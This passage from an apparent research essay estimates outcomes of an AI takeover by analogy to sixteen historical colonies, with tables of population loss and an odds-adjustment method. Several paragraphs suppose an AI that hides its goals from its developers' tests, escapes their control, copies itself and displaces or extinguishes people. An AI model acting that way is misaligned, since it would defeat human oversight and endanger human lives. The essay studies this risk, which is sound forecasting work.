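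Freitas-Groff also calculates the true extinction rate at which there would be only a 1 percent chance of seeing no extinctions. For *n* independent cases, that rate is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), or 25 percent for 16 cases. The 16 colonies are therefore compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 25 percent. These cases are also whole countries, and nobody has the complete list of separate peoples needed to calculate a rate for peoples.

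### Combining the two rates

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a probability *q* that a powerful AI would resemble a settler and 1 − *q* that it would resemble the rulers of a colony of rule. Then

chance of the outcome = *q* × settler rate + (1 − *q*) × rate in colonies of rule

The next table gives the results for three values of *q*, with the four African colonies counted first as settler colonies and then as colonies of rule.

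| Value of *q* | Severe loss (African four as settler) | Severe loss (African four as rule) | Lasting minority (African four as settler) | Lasting minority (African four as rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% | 52% | 25% | 42% |
| 80% | 47% | 71% | 40% | 67% |

If the four African colonies are classified as settler colonies, increasing the probability that an AI resembles settlers from 20 to 80 percent raises the forecast for population loss by only 10 points. If they are classified as colonies of rule, the same change raises it by 38 points. Two people who agree about AI and about every event in colonial history could therefore make forecasts that differ by 24 points because they classified these four countries differently.

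A forecaster who pools the two categories is still making a judgment about resemblance, because pooling sets *q* to the settler colonies' share of the list, which is 63 percent under one coding and 38 percent under the other.

The formula also assumes that AI must resemble one of the two categories. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that it resembles neither, and divides the rest equally between them. If the African four count as colonies of rule, the two categories together contribute 26 percentage points to the forecast. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the total lies between 26 and 76 percent. A forecaster who thought an AI would most resemble an enclave's owners would have this problem, because the three enclaves are too few and too unrepresentative to give a rate.

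All these figures assume that an AI with its own goals has already overpowered people. If the chance of that is 10 percent, a 52 percent chance of severe loss becomes about 5 percent overall. Writing "5.2 percent" would make the result look measured, when the 10 percent and the value of *q* are both guesses. Publishing the guesses and the range is more honest than publishing the product.

### Few cases, and most of them British

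Severe loss occurred in five of the six settler colonies and two of the ten colonies of rule. If the 16 colonies were random, independent draws, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the true rate of severe loss would be 36 to nearly 100 percent for settler colonies and 3 to 56 percent for colonies of rule. These intervals overlap. If the African colonies are counted as settler colonies, the intervals become 19 to 81 percent and 4 to 78 percent, so the data could not show a difference between the two categories.

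The colonies aren't independent cases either. Britain ruled 11 of the 16, leaving aside its brief occupation of Java, and those 11 include all five in which native people became a lasting minority. Colonists moved between colonies, as when sheep farmers from Tasmania helped found Melbourne. What happened in one colony could also affect the next. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* points out that the British settled New Zealand about 50 years after Australia, when they were embarrassed by the treatment of Aboriginal people and did not want to repeat it.

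Statisticians have a rough formula for how much related cases are worth. If the outcomes of any two colonies have a correlation of *r*, then *n* colonies contain about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten settler colonies are worth fewer than two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is hard to believe that it is zero for Tasmania and Victoria.

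Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way. When Freitas-Groff treated every AI company, patent or publication as a separate risk, he got a chance of extinction 10 to 100 times higher than when he treated superhuman AI as a single development. He calls it unrealistic to assume the risks are independent. Companies copy each other's methods, so if one builds a safe or a dangerous system, the others are more likely to do the same.

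A less obvious problem is that the outcomes were already well known when the sorting began. Anyone who puts Fiji with the settler colonies or sets the threshold for severe loss at one half knows roughly how that will affect the result. At a threshold of one tenth, Fiji, Algeria and the Congo would also count as severe, and the pooled rate would rise from 44 to 63 percent. One can easily end up with the table one expected, because none of these choices is unreasonable.

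A forecaster could guard against this by writing down the definitions and predicted rates, then testing them on colonies that were not used to set them. Hawaii, Argentina, Taiwan, Burma, the Philippines and the Japanese settlement of Hokkaido would be good first choices, and would reduce Britain's share of the list. If the gap between the two groups were much smaller in the new set, the original 63-point gap probably came from which colonies happened to be chosen.

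### How AI differs from a human colonizer

Even perfectly accurate rates would describe humans who crossed an ocean. An AI would differ from them in at least five ways that shift the forecast in different directions.

The people at risk from AI build and train it, whereas Aboriginal Australians had no say in what the British valued. Developers can try to give a system some concern for people, test it, and discard it if it behaves badly, which should make both a takeover and harsh treatment afterward less likely. Freitas-Groff likewise mentions human design as a reason the rates from the animal cases might be too high. People also start with the same technology as the AI, because they own it. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* lists a small technological gap and quick adoption of the stronger side's tools among the things that help the weaker side.

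Building the AI also creates a risk. Native peoples usually knew that the newcomers were strangers, but people may let an AI run their power grids and armies because they believe they have trained it well. If the training failed and nobody noticed, the AI would begin with access that no colonizer had. On balance, being the builders still seems to favor people, but only while their tests can detect an AI that is hiding its goals.

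An AI would also not bring germs by accident, which lowers the forecast for population loss more than anything else on this list. Eight of the peoples on the list had long lived with Eurasian diseases. By most estimates, none of the eight lost half its population, even though four of them faced settlers who wanted their land.

Using that zero as the new rate would be a mistake, because the settlers in all four places also needed African workers, and an AI with capable robots would not need human ones. The case most like such an AI would be a colonizer who wanted the land, had no use for the people and brought no new disease, and none of the 16 fits. The nearest example outside the list may be Russia's deportation of the Circassians, which cleared the northeastern coast of the Black Sea for the empire's own subjects. A great many people died on the way, and most of the survivors ended up in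 the Ottoman Empire. This suggests immunity alone would not save a people whose land somebody else wanted, though it is only one case, and I chose it knowing the outcome.

Copying, by contrast, would make settlement easier. Colonial governments had to persuade settlers to move, and Australia never found enough settlers for New Guinea. An AI could start another copy of itself wherever it had a suitable computer, without paying for passage or waiting for a child to grow up. Remote or unattractive land would therefore give people less protection than it gave the hunter-gatherers of Bechuanaland. The supply of chips and robots would limit the number of copies at first, so the effect would grow over time.

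Nobody knows how much faster AI would change the world. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to an AI that changes the world at the pace of a biological species and half to one whose pace depends on how much computing it does. Greater speed would be bad for people, because many of the protections that native peoples eventually gained, such as votes, courts and the sympathy of city-dwellers, took generations to arrive.

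An AI that had escaped its developer's control would also have no equivalent of a home government. Officials who answered to London sometimes restrained settlers, as in Fiji and after the Myall Creek murders, so the lack of such a superior raises the forecast for every outcome. The effect may be modest, since home governments also paid for wars of conquest. Rivalry among several AIs would not necessarily restrain them in a home government's place. European states competed for Africa, yet they agreed on rules for claiming its territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, in which no African ruler took part.

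Finally, settlers left survivors, but an AI could leave none, which is the main reason to distrust the row of zeros for extinction. The reasons people survived settlers might not apply to an AI. Some land was too poor to farm, a few native workers were useful, and settlers gained little by killing the last survivors in remote country. Many families survived through marriage or forced unions with the newcomers, as in the Bass Strait islands, but an AI could not have children with people. Above all, colonizers needed the same air, water and temperatures as the people they displaced. If a machine economy overheated the planet, survivors would have nowhere to recover.

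This raises the chance of extinction far more than the chance of losing self-rule, because humans would already have lost self-rule. It shows only that the physical limits on settlers would not stop an AI from wiping out humanity, not that the AI would want to.

A forecaster can turn these differences into numbers by using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Freitas-Groff recommends starting from the reference class and then asking how much each further argument should multiply the odds. Suppose two forecasters both start from the 52 percent chance of severe loss in the table, which is odds of about 1.07 to 1, and consider the first four differences:

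| Difference | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| People train the AI | × 1/3 | × 1/2 |
| No accidental germs | × 1/4 | × 1/2 |
| It can copy itself | × 2 | × 3 |
| No home government | × 2 | × 3 |
| Combined | × 1/3 | × 2.25 |
| Resulting chance | 26% | 71% |

The two agree on the direction of every adjustment and differ by at most a factor of two on any one of them, yet they end up 45 points apart. That is more than the 38-point difference from varying *q* between 20 and 80 percent. Reclassifying Kenya or finding a better census for Algeria would not bring them much closer, because they disagree about how AI works.
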